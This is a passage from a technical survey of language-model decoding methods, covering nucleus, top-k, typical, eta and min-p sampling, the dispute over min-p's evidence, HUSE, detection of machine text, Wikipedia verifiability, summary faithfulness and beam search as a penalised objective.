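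Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a much simpler model that predicts each word from counts of five-word sequences. Its raw output made sense over short stretches. After they mixed a uniform distribution into its predictions, the text turned to nonsense as soon as the sampler drew a word that the counts did not support, because the model then had no counts for the preceding sequence of words. A neural network generalises better than this model, and they call their mixture an idealised assumption.

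Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail. In the example with 40,000 bad tokens, a temperature of 0.9 reduces their combined probability from 1% to about 0.2%, and the chance of drawing at least one in 200 tokens falls from 87% to about a third. But a lower temperature also favors the most likely of the good tokens, so lowering it far enough makes the repetitive loops return. Holtzman and colleagues found that repetition rose severely at temperatures below 0.9.

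### Why a fixed k fails

Top-k sampling removes the whole tail if k matches the number of good candidates. Two invented examples show why no single k can match that number every time.

In the first case the distribution is flat. After "She walked into the", 500 nouns might be reasonable, each with a probability of 0.0019, for a total of 0.95. Top-k sampling with k = 40 discards 460 of them, and the text becomes blander than it needs to be.

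In the second case the distribution is peaked. One token has a probability of 0.97, the next 39 share 0.01, and the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.02. With k = 40, the decoder keeps 39 poor candidates and draws one of them about 1% of the time. Rescaling slightly raises their probabilities. This is as bad as the 1% tail above. Setting k = 640 suits the flat case but would be worse here.

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps all 500 nouns in the first case and only one token in the second. Holtzman and colleagues report that the nucleus usually contains between one and a thousand tokens.

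The measurements by Holtzman and colleagues support nucleus sampling less clearly than this reasoning does. With k = 640, top-k sampling matched nucleus sampling's Self-BLEU and came closer to the rate of loops in human text, though its perplexity was a little further from that of human text. On a combined score that includes human ratings, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and top-k sampling 0.94. Holtzman and colleagues object that large values of k produce texts whose probabilities vary a lot, which they take as a sign of incoherence. Still, much of top-k sampling's poor reputation comes from the small values of k in common use.

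### A target with no term for truth

Holtzman and colleagues argue that good output should have a perplexity "close to" that of human text, whereas earlier decoders searched for text with the lowest perplexity. On this view, a decoder can make text too predictable as well as too surprising.

That criterion does not measure factual accuracy. In the bridge example from the first section, replacing 1932 (probability 0.40) with 1931 (0.25) in a 200-token text with a perplexity of 12.38 would raise the perplexity to only 12.41, if the other probabilities stayed the same. The increase would be the same whether the change corrected the date or made it wrong. Self-BLEU and the loop count do not measure accuracy either, and the unicorn story contains no facts to check.

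In one published example, the prompt came from a real news story about whales stranded on the coast of Western Australia, in which veterinary researchers blamed poor nutrition. The nucleus sampling version instead has calves "caught in the nets of whaling stations" and then moves on to petrels. Holtzman and colleagues note that the model seems to confuse whales with birds, but they judge this sample better than the alternatives, and it is more readable, since the others looped or turned to gibberish.

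"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" suggested a "more semantic utility function" for future work, or a goal for the decoder that takes meaning into account. Most later truncation rules still aimed only for varied text that resembled human writing.

### Locally typical and eta sampling

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, started from research on human communication. The information content of a token is −log p, so unlikely tokens carry more information. The average over the whole distribution is its entropy:

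H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Speakers tend to avoid words that carry far more or far less information than expected. Locally typical sampling therefore ranks tokens by how close their information content, −log p, is to its expected value, H, and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold τ.

This can exclude the most probable token. In the bridge example, H is about 1.92 (using natural logarithms). The information content is 0.92 for 1932, 1.39 for 1931, 1.90 for 1933 and 2.30 for 1930. With τ = 0.2, a setting that Meister and colleagues used for stories, the decoder keeps only 1933 and 1930 and excludes the two most probable tokens, 1932 and 1931. This may not matter for a story, but it is a strange rule for choosing a date. With τ = 0.95, the decoder keeps the same tokens as nucleus sampling at p = 0.95.

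Meister and colleagues claimed that their method produced text as good as or better than other samplers did, with less repetition. They generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with another model, BART. Crowd workers rated the stories for fluency, coherence and interest, and the summaries for fluency and relevance, on a scale from 1 to 5. The stories scored between 4.09 and 4.15 under all samplers, with standard errors of 0.02, and human stories scored 4.12. Nobody checked the summaries for errors. The repetition scores in the story test were no better than those of nucleus sampling at p = 0.95. The clearer advantage was that repetition stayed low over a wide range of τ, so τ needed less careful tuning.

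Hewitt and colleagues had a different complaint about nucleus sampling, which is that it cuts too much when the distribution is peaked. For a text that starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so with p = 0.95 no other Donald can appear. Their alternative, eta sampling, keeps every token whose probability exceeds

η = min( ε, √ε × exp(−H) )

where ε is a small number such as 0.0009. The first term protects any token with a reasonable probability of its own. The second lowers the threshold when the distribution is very flat, so that a long list of plausible words can survive. In the bridge example, ε = 0.0009 sets the threshold at 0.0009 and lets through all the odd tokens, which have a probability of 0.001. At ε = 0.002 they are gone.

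Eta sampling and nucleus sampling scored almost the same on MAUVE, an automatic measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a collection of machine texts resembles human ones. Eta sampling scored 0.880 against 0.874 for nucleus sampling with the smallest GPT-2, and 0.942 against 0.944 with the largest. Crowd workers also read the opening of a long document and chose which of two endings more plausibly belonged to it. They preferred eta sampling in 53% of cases and nucleus sampling in 40%.

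Eta sampling also escaped repetitive loops more often than nucleus sampling. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each five more times. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 47% of continuations with nucleus sampling and 26% with eta sampling. When the nucleus contains only the repeated token, nucleus sampling has to choose it, just as greedy decoding would.

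The same caution helped on a factual prompt that listed countries and their capitals. Nucleus sampling allowed only the correct capital, while eta sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that nucleus sampling may therefore be better for answering questions. This was a single prompt, but it shows how a rule that makes text more lifelike can also allow more wrong answers.

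### Min-p sampling and the dispute over its evidence

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a simpler threshold. Min-p sampling keeps every token for which

P(x) ≥ p_base × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the top token and p_base is usually between 0.05 and 0.1. With p_base = 0.1, a token stays if it is at least a tenth as probable as the favourite.

At T = 1, min-p keeps the four years in the bridge example, as nucleus sampling does with p = 0.9. The two methods differ at high temperatures. At T = 2, the four years together have a probability of 0.37, so nucleus sampling has to include 85 odd tokens to reach 0.9. Min-p still removes every odd token, because each is a twentieth as probable as 1932. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example in which the model has to complete a definition of a rainbow with the word "light". At T = 3, min-p gives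 "light" a probability of 81% and nucleus sampling gives it 38%.

They claimed better quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. Unlike most researchers working on truncation, they included tests with right and wrong answers. The table gives the accuracy of Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

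| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 6.5% | 26.3% | 0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 24.6% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy clearly falls less with min-p than with nucleus sampling as the temperature rises. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and most of the min-p scores are close to that. At a temperature of 3, min-p seems to keep the output readable enough to contain an answer, but the answer is no better than a guess. On GSM8K, both methods did best at the lowest temperature in the table, where nucleus sampling was slightly ahead. Someone who wanted correct answers would use a low temperature and have little need for min-p.

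The min-p paper ranked 18th by review score among all submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) then re-examined its evidence and rejected its main claims. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that the project began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all samplers were about equally good, and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

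Their first objection concerns the human ratings. The original study had collected scores for min-p, nucleus sampling and plain temperature sampling, but left out those for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with each of the other two methods on quality and variety at three temperatures, for a total of 12 tests. Min-p was significantly better in five. With 12 tests, a few results may be significant by chance, and after a standard correction for this, only the result for quality at a temperature of 3 remained significant. Nguyen and colleagues had pooled all the data into one test, including a condition in which nucleus sampling ran with p = 0.1, a very restrictive setting.

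The second objection is about tuning, because a method given more attempts to find a good setting will tend to record a higher best score. Schaeffer and colleagues ran GSM8K with nine families and sizes of model, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule, and compared the best scores after giving each sampler the same number of attempts. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the prompts were wrongly formatted for most of the models, a second run gave nearly the same result, with min-p ahead for 2 of 12 models.

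A third piece of evidence came from a language model judging creative writing. Nguyen and colleagues had reported the better of two win rates for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) and the worse of two for nucleus sampling (50.1% rather than 50.4%). Using the better figure for both would still put min-p 1.6 points ahead, but that lead means little without error margins. They also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, which they had based on a search for the term.

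Nguyen and colleagues replied with a new human evaluation. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p came out ahead in it only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. The later version of *Turning Up the Heat* still claims that min-p is superior and defends comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users often choose a temperature first. It also says that min-p and nucleus sampling perform about equally at temperatures up to 0.5.

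The two sides are partly answering different questions. Min-p probably helps if a user insists on a high temperature, but the evidence for it is poor if the user can choose any setting. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures. They add that new evidence could change their conclusion, since they examined only the original data and tests run with the original code.

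*Top-H Decoding* (2025) introduces a sampling rule that limits the entropy of the tokens it keeps, and claims gains of up to 25.63% over min-p on creative writing. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), by Ding, Li and colleagues, describes top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling as all extremely sensitive to temperature, although min-p was supposed to fix that weakness. After the min-p dispute, such claims need a comparison in which all methods are tuned equally before anyone relies on them.

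### Settings across seven models

Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024) tested settings more broadly in *Decoding Decoded*. They used seven models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, to continue news articles, Wikipedia entries and stories. They produced 2.2 million continuations using 60 combinations of decoder and setting, plus one method that needs no setting. Diversity in the table is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences in a text that are not repeats. All scores range from 0 to 100.

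| Decoder | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 50 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 10.6 | 25.2 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 66.1 | 82.9 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 87.6 | 90.1 |
| Human writers | 93.3 | 100 |

Models newer than GPT-2 clearly still repeated themselves at low temperatures, and some reasoning models still do. Nucleus sampling again did best at the settings that Holtzman and colleagues had recommended, but plain sampling at a temperature of 1.0 now did about as well. The tail of unlikely tokens may be less of a problem in newer models, but we can't be sure because the two studies used different measures.

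Garces Arias and colleagues also combined diversity, MAUVE and a coherence score into one number. Some of the best results came from GPT-2 XL, the oldest and smallest model, while the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2 was among the worst with badly chosen settings. They conclude that the decoder can matter as much as the size of the model. This holds for the qualities they measured, but GPT-2 XL can presumably reproduce far fewer facts than the newer models, and the combined score does not reflect that difference.

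They suggest that accuracy in news and encyclopedia text may require tighter control over coherence, but they did not test this. Their coherence score is the average log-probability that another language model assigns to the text, and beam search scored highest even though its output was mostly repetition. All their results come from models without supervised fine-tuning, the further training on example answers that usually turns a raw model into an assistant.

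## Human-sounding text against verifiable text, 2019 to 2020

Nucleus sampling became known for doing well in tests of whether machine text resembles human writing. At about the same time, other researchers began checking whether the claims in machine text were true. Beam search scored close to zero for resemblance to human writing, but it did best when people checked its sentences against Wikipedia.

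### A score for passing as human

Human ratings alone can overrate a model, because a program that copies sentences from its training data would get excellent ratings without being able to write anything new. Perplexity on human text can underrate one. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that an otherwise perfect model that cannot produce one of the test sentences gets an infinitely bad perplexity. They proposed a combined score, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), to measure both quality and variety. Nucleus sampling narrowly beat top-k sampling on this score.

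HUSE starts from a guessing game. A judge receives a text, which comes from a person half the time and from the model half the time, and has to guess the source. The best possible judge knows how often people would write this text and how often the model would, and picks the likelier source. If people and the model produce every text equally often, even this judge is wrong half the time. If they never produce the same text, the judge is always right. Doubling the judge's error rate gives a score from 0 to 1, which equals the overlap between the two distributions:

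L* = Σ min( P_human(y), P_model(y) ), summed over all possible texts y

The bridge example shows how this score can conflict with accuracy. Suppose that many people write "The bridge opened in", each about a different bridge, and always add the correct year. The model doesn't know which bridge they mean, but its probabilities match how often people write each continuation. The table gives the overlap next to the accuracy figures from the first section:

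| Decoder | Overlap with human text | Chance of the correct year |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 33% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.90 | 28% |
| Plain sampling | 1.00 | 26% |

The decoders rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Plain sampling gives each year as often as the human writers do, so no judge could tell its text from theirs, but it usually gives the wrong year for the bridge in question.

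Nobody knows the true probability that people would write a given text, so Hashimoto and colleagues estimate the score as follows:

1. Collect human and machine texts for the same kind of prompt. They used 100 of each.
2. Ask 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each text is, and take the average. This stands in for how often people would write it. On comments from the website Reddit, the ratings closely tracked real frequencies, with a correlation of 0.92.
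3. Compute the log-probability that the model gives each text, divided by its length.
4. Guess the source of each text from the 16 texts that are most similar to it on these two numbers.
5. Double the share of wrong guesses.

They also computed a quality score from the ratings alone. If adding the model's probabilities makes the guesses more accurate, the extra accuracy must come from a lack of variety, so they defined diversity as 1 + HUSE − quality. They then tested two temperatures on two tasks, writing headlines for news stories and replying to Reddit comments.

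| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Lowering the temperature made the texts look much better to the raters, but HUSE fell because the texts became less varied. At a temperature of 1.0, the headline model sometimes produced nonsense, such as a headline about vaccines that ended with "effective against go-it-alone study says". At 0.7, it almost never produced some phrases that people do write. For example, one human headline said that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had shaken up their "front office", and the model gave this unusual phrase a very low probability. Hashimoto and colleagues left beam search out of the experiment because its outputs vary so little that its HUSE is about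 zero.

A low HUSE is good evidence that a model's text differs from human text, but a high HUSE is weaker evidence that it doesn't differ, because a classifier using only two numbers may miss differences that a better classifier would find.

### How the decoders ranked

Holtzman and colleagues used HUSE to compare decoders for GPT-2 Large, with 200 texts per decoder and 20 ratings per text.

| Decoder | HUSE |
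|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Plain sampling | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 0.08 |

The top scores need a qualification, because when Holtzman and colleagues first tried HUSE, both top-k and nucleus sampling scored nearly 0, although people liked the texts. They scored so low because truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero. If 5% of the tokens people write fall outside the nucleus, only about one in 28,500 human texts of 200 tokens would contain none of them, and nucleus sampling could never produce the other texts. A judge who knows the model's probabilities can immediately identify those texts as human.

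To get around this, they mixed the truncated distribution with the full one, giving the full distribution a weight of 0.1. The score of 0.97 therefore belongs to this mixture, not to nucleus sampling alone. The mixture seems reasonable for comparing truncation rules with each other, but it hides the difference between truncated text and human text that had produced the scores near zero.

HUSE also has no direct way to penalise false claims. Crowd workers rate how typical a sentence is, and a headline with the wrong year can be typical. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the reference texts could come from experts instead of representing ordinary human writing. If those texts were accurate, the ideal judge would recognise many false sentences as machine-made, though the practical version would still depend on whether crowd workers noticed the errors.

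### People and detectors notice different things

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) asked people to distinguish machine-written text from human-written text. They generated the machine texts with GPT-2 Large, using top-k sampling with k = 40, nucleus sampling with p = 0.96, and plain sampling. For each decoding method, they collected about 250,000 machine texts and as many human texts from the web. They then trained a detector on these texts using BERT, a neural network that reads a whole passage and can learn to classify it.

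The human judges first saw 16 tokens of a text and guessed its source. They could change their guess each time the excerpt doubled in length, until they had seen all 192 tokens. Untrained crowd workers did no better than chance even at full length, so Ippolito and colleagues recruited university students and took them through ten examples before the task.

The table gives the share of correct guesses on 192-token texts, where the model started from one token of human text. Random guessing would give 50%. The simple detector only counts how often each token appears.

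| Decoder | BERT detector | Simple detector | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Plain sampling | 79% | 59% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to recognise and the easiest for the detectors. Together, the students judged only about 75 to 90 machine texts per decoder, so the gap between nucleus and plain sampling may be chance. Ippolito and colleagues treat the two as equally hard to spot. Two randomly chosen student raters agreed on only 59% of the texts, while the best raters were right at least 85% of the time.

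Both the detectors and the students were more accurate on longer excerpts. When the model wrote without a human opening, accuracy for the nucleus and plain sampling detectors rose from 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% at 192 tokens. The top-k detector exceeded 80% at 16 tokens. It reached about 90% with two tokens, because a text without an opening has to start with one of the same 40 tokens. Adding a single token of human text as an opening reduced this to about 65%. The students' most common answer after 16 tokens was "possibly human", and their overall accuracy at full length was 71.4%.

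Ippolito and colleagues explain the pattern by differences in what people and programs can detect. People notice contradictions and odd claims, which often start with an unlikely word. Top-k sampling excludes most unlikely words, so it makes fewer such mistakes. But it also overuses common words, which readers don't notice but a program can count. At the first step, top-k sampling put 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, while human writers and the other two decoders needed at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. The researchers conclude that improvements in decoding have "primarily optimized for fooling humans". They add that nucleus sampling would overuse common words too if p were low enough, and some systems were already using p = 0.5.

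Top-k sampling with k = 40 did badly on HUSE, at 0.19, but well with the students, because HUSE gives the judge access to the model's probabilities and the students had only the text.

False claims sometimes helped the students recognise machine text, such as one that called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital". But they mistook a smoothly written top-k text about art education for human writing, though it claimed that the number of art academies in the United States had risen by 50 percent in one year. Nobody had asked them to check the figure. A decoder that avoids visible mistakes may therefore leave false claims that are harder to notice.

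Detectors' accuracy depended heavily on how the text was decoded. One that Ippolito and colleagues trained on top-k text was right about 90% of the time on top-k text, 57% on nucleus text and 44% on plain samples, which is worse than guessing. Training on nucleus text gave the best overall results, with 78% to 81% accuracy on all three. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review, reports the same pattern in later work and describes nucleus text as generally the hardest to detect. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compared 37 settings of six decoders and found that changing the settings alone could make leading detectors fail.

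*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) attributes the detectability of generated text to truncation itself, with evidence that includes proprietary models. Excluding improbable tokens makes text more fluent, but people use those tokens, so their absence makes the text detectable. The same effect pushed HUSE towards zero in 2019.

### Checking sentences against Wikipedia

These results don't show which decoder is more accurate, because a detector identifies whether a person or a machine wrote a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*. They call a sentence verifiable if Wikipedia can confirm or disprove it.

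Their procedure had four steps:

1. Take the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017 and use the title and first sentence of each as a prompt.
2. Let a language model continue the prompt for 256 tokens. The main results come from a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they had trained on about 16 billion words of news.
3. Split the continuation into sentences, keep the first five, and replace pronouns with the names they refer to, so that each sentence makes sense alone.
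4. Pass each sentence to an automatic fact checker. It looks for relevant Wikipedia pages, picks out relevant sentences, and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

They report two main figures. The first, which they call a kind of recall, is the share of all generated sentences that are supported. The second, which they call a kind of precision, is the share of supported sentences among those that are either supported or refuted. It measures how often the text is right when someone can check it.

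A decoder could score well on both measures by repeating one true sentence, so Massarelli and colleagues also computed versions that count repeated facts once. Two sentences count as the same fact if they get the same label from the same evidence.

Massarelli and colleagues tuned every decoder with a smaller model, on prompts from 2018, to produce as many distinct supported sentences as possible. The best settings were k = 2 for top-k sampling, p = 0.4 for nucleus sampling and a beam size of 15. Both sampling settings are very cautious. For the bridge prompt, p = 0.4 would leave only 1932 to choose from, so nucleus sampling would be the same as greedy decoding. Because of the tuning, the sampling results are close to the best that sampling could do in this test, and the researchers found that raising k or p made accuracy worse.

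According to the automatic checker, Wikipedia supported 25.5% of the sentences from beam search, 19.6% from greedy decoding, 13.9% from nucleus sampling and 13.0% from top-k sampling. Among only the sentences on which the checker reached a verdict, the supported shares were 84.5%, 78.7%, 70.8% and 70.2%, in the same order.

The checker was poor, however, so its high precision scores are not reliable. When Massarelli and colleagues compared it with human annotators, it had found only 46% of the supported sentences and 6% of the refuted ones. Its "supported" verdicts were right 81% of the time and its "refuted" verdicts 53%. It marked only 36.6% of sentences taken from Wikipedia itself as supported.

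### What the annotators found

The human check covered continuations of 200 prompts, with five annotations for each. It left out nucleus sampling.

| Decoder | Supported | Supported, out of those supported or refuted | Supported, repeats counted once | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 27.2% | 41.4% | 20.1% | 16.0% |
| Greedy | 32.5% | 42.2% | 17.6% | 35.6% |
| Beam search, 15 | 44.6% | 64.6% | 20.1% | 38.7% |
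| Beam search with blocking | 38.2% | 56.9% | 19.7% | 31.6% |
| Delayed beam search | 35.4% | 50.2% | 23.3% | 25.0% |

Beam search produced more supported sentences than top-k sampling, but no more distinct supported facts. In five sentences it made 2.2 supported statements on average, against 1.4 for top-k, but both averaged 1.0 when repeated facts were counted once. Its advantage was in precision, and repetition doesn't explain it, since with repeats counted once, 65.1% of beam search's checkable sentences were supported, compared with 41.2% for top-k. Based on these averages, roughly 24 of every 100 sentences from beam search were false, compared with 39 from top-k sampling.

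Massarelli and colleagues conclude that decoders that look for probable text are more accurate than those that sample. The human check supports this for beam search but hardly for greedy decoding, whose precision was less than one point above that of top-k sampling. The automatic checker had found a gap of more than eight points, perhaps because it missed many false sentences. Greedy decoding also produced fewer distinct facts, and about 44 in 100 of its sentences were false. Keeping several candidate texts therefore improved precision much more than removing the last bit of randomness did, but the comparison is limited because sampling with k = 2 has little randomness to remove.

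One possible reason a wider search helps so much is that beam search can drop a sentence opening that leads only to improbable endings, while greedy decoding has to keep it. In the tests, sentences with a higher average log-probability per token were more likely to be supported, which fits this explanation.

Another reason is that the prompt contains a sentence from Wikipedia, so a decoder that repeats it gets credit for a supported statement. In an example Massarelli and colleagues chose to illustrate repetition, beam search repeatedly copied a whole sentence from the prompt, which identified Princess Margaret as the younger daughter of King George VI. Counting repeats once limits this advantage to one fact per continuation, but beam search produced only about one distinct supported fact per continuation in total.

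A randomly chosen example is more favourable to beam search. The prompt introduced the Boston gangster Whitey Bulger. Beam search added several correct details that weren't in the prompt, such as his capture in Santa Monica in 2011 and his two life sentences, but then started to repeat itself. Top-k sampling also mentioned the life sentences but said he was released in 2014, before he was found dead in his cell.

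The decoders differed less in fluency. The annotators marked 1.4% of the top-k sentences and 1.8% of the beam search sentences as ungrammatical.

The prompts probably made the task easier than usual because they came from popular Wikipedia pages, whose subjects appear often in the news. When Massarelli and colleagues used random pages instead, they found fewer supported sentences. Training on Wikipedia instead of news did not solve the problem. The small Wikipedia-trained model tended to produce endless lists of names, imitating Wikipedia's lists, and these could not be verified because they made no claims.

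### Sampling only the first token

Massarelli and colleagues suggest that randomness does the most harm at certain points in a sentence, such as in the middle of a name. They designed delayed beam search to avoid randomness at those points. It samples the first L tokens of each sentence, then finishes with beam search. The method behaves much like beam search when L is small and much like ordinary sampling when L is large.

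The best setting was L = 1, where the decoder sampled one token from the 100 most probable and then used a beam of 6 for the rest of the sentence. If it always started with the most probable word, it would often repeat the previous sentence. An opening such as "After" or "Born" makes a new statement more likely, and beam search then chooses the names and dates. As L grew, the number of distinct supported sentences fell towards that of top-k sampling.

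In the human check, delayed beam search produced the most distinct supported facts, at 23.3% of sentences, with much less repetition than beam search. Its precision was 50.2%, about nine points above top-k sampling but more than fourteen below beam search. By the estimate used above, about 35% of its sentences were false. Delayed beam search might suit someone who wants more facts and is willing to check them, but anyone who can't check them is probably better off with fewer, more reliable statements.

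In the Princess Margaret example, a sampled opening led to a factual error. The text generated with delayed beam search correctly gave her 1960 marriage to the photographer Antony Armstrong-Jones. Its third sentence, which began with the sampled word "After", had her divorcing him in 1978 and marrying Peter Townsend the same year. The divorce is real, but she never remarried. "After" required a later event, and the decoder produced a plausible but false one.

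Blocking repeated phrases had a similar problem. This method runs ordinary beam search but forbids any sequence of 20 tokens that has already appeared. It produced the most distinct supported facts by the automatic check, but human annotators found slightly fewer than with ordinary beam search. The output often repeated a phrase with a word or two changed, which the ban allowed. For Princess Margaret, the younger of two sisters, these changes turned a true sentence into false ones that called her "the eldest daughter" and then "the eldest child".

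Later researchers developed the idea of varying randomness within a sentence. Factual-nucleus sampling, for instance, reduces it gradually after the first token.

### Faithfulness in summaries

A summary is judged on whether it is faithful to its source document, because that document determines what the summary may claim. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, compared greedy decoding, beam search with a beam of 10 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. They used the summarisation model BART on two standard collections of English news articles, CNN/DM and XSum. Crowd workers who had passed a test rated 200 summaries per decoder from each collection, and each summary received three ratings.

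| Decoder | CNN/DM, no factual error | XSum, no factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| Beam search, 10 | 98.0% | 43.5% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 81.5% | 32.0% |

Nucleus sampling clearly produced the least faithful summaries on both collections. Wan and colleagues describe beam search as consistently the most faithful, but in their ratings it ranked first only on CNN/DM. On XSum, greedy decoding was ahead by three summaries in 200, a difference too small to mean much.

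The difference between the collections probably comes from their training data. XSum pairs each article with a single sentence, and Wan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 70% of its human reference summaries contain claims that the article doesn't support. A model that learns from such examples gives unsupported claims a high probability, so a search for probable summaries will find them. These are model errors, as defined in the first section, and a wider beam is unlikely to remove them.

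Automatic measures showed a similar pattern across a range of settings. One of them, DAE, flags a summary if the article doesn't appear to support the relations between the summary's words. On CNN/DM, it flagged 8.2% of greedy summaries. The share fell to 5.8% with a beam of 2 and 3.3% with a beam of 10, and it rose to 10.1% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.5 and 21.6% at p = 0.9. Unlike the early translation systems, BART didn't get worse as the beam widened, but the widest beam tested was 10.

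The nucleus sampling results for BART on XSum look wrong. The error rate is about 76% at every value of p, even at 0.1, where it should be almost the same as the 65% for greedy decoding. The paper doesn't explain this. PEGASUS behaves as expected on the same articles. Its error rate is 68.3% both with greedy decoding and at p = 0.1, then rises to 76.2% at p = 0.9. The conclusion that more randomness makes summaries less faithful therefore seems sound, but the BART figures for low p shouldn't count as evidence for it.

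A summariser can become more faithful just by copying sentences from the article. This could explain some of beam search's advantage, although the raters also found its CNN/DM summaries more informative than the greedy ones. They often disagreed about informativeness, so those ratings are weaker evidence than the faithfulness ratings.

Wan and colleagues also found that the beam often contained a better summary than the one beam search returned. As the beam widened, the most faithful candidate in it improved much more than the most probable one. They used this in two ways. The first was to generate ten candidates and return the one that scored best on a combination of automatic faithfulness measures. The second, lookahead, applies such a measure while the summary is still incomplete. For each of the five most probable next tokens, the decoder quickly writes out a full summary and scores the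 token by

log P(summary so far) + w × faithfulness of the full summary

where w sets how much faithfulness counts. In their illustration, the model's most probable next word is "World", but the summary that follows from it is unfaithful. Lookahead chooses "British" instead, which leads to a faithful one.

On XSum, choosing among candidates raised the share of summaries without errors from 43.5% to 49.5%, and beam search with lookahead raised it to 56.5%. On CNN/DM, where there was little room for improvement, both methods reached 98.5%. Lookahead took about 3 seconds per summary, compared with 0.4 for greedy decoding. Wan and colleagues then trained a new model on the lookahead summaries. With greedy decoding, the new model took about half a second per summary, and DAE flagged 58% of its XSum summaries, down from 65% for the original model.

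These gains came from adding a measure of faithfulness, which the model's probability alone doesn't provide. Such measures are unreliable, and a decoder that optimises them could favour text they wrongly score as faithful, but the human ratings improved as well.

BART and PEGASUS are small, specialised models by today's standards, and there is little newer evidence on how the decoding methods compare. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) repeats the ranking, with beam search first, greedy decoding second and random sampling last, but takes it from earlier studies, including Wan and colleagues'. It aims to train models not to write summaries that are highly probable but unfaithful, which would be unnecessary if beam search had solved the problem. Chat systems have largely dropped beam search, partly because, according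 to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, it produces similar outputs for different prompts.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tested newer models, though without beam search. It compared human summaries of documents from five collections with summaries that five models generated, first with greedy decoding and then with nucleus sampling at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. Under every condition, including one with a simpler prompt, the human summaries won between 68% and 74% of the comparisons on faithfulness. The models' summaries were more coherent, and the human ones never won more than half of the comparisons on that measure.

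## The objective each decoder implies, 2020 to 2026

Beam search did well when people checked facts and summaries, yet it often misses the most probable text, and in translation that text may be empty. Its success therefore can't come only from finding probable text. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, worked backwards from the output. They looked for a quantity that an exact search would have to maximise in order to return the same text as beam search. (Meister later led the work on locally typical sampling.)

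### Beam search as a penalised search

Their answer uses surprisal, which is another name for information content. The surprisal of the token chosen at step t is

sₜ = −log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with a probability of 0.5 has 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6. The surprisals of a text add up to minus its log-probability, so the most probable text has the smallest total. The penalised search picks the text x that maximises

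log P(x) − λ × R(x)

where R is a penalty and λ sets its strength. For greedy decoding the penalty is

R(x) = Σₜ (sₜ − mₜ)²

where mₜ is the lowest surprisal available at step t, which belongs to the most probable token. The penalty is zero if every token was the most probable one at its step, and otherwise it is positive. With λ = 0, the search returns the most probable text. As λ grows without limit, every text with a positive penalty loses, and only the greedy text is left.

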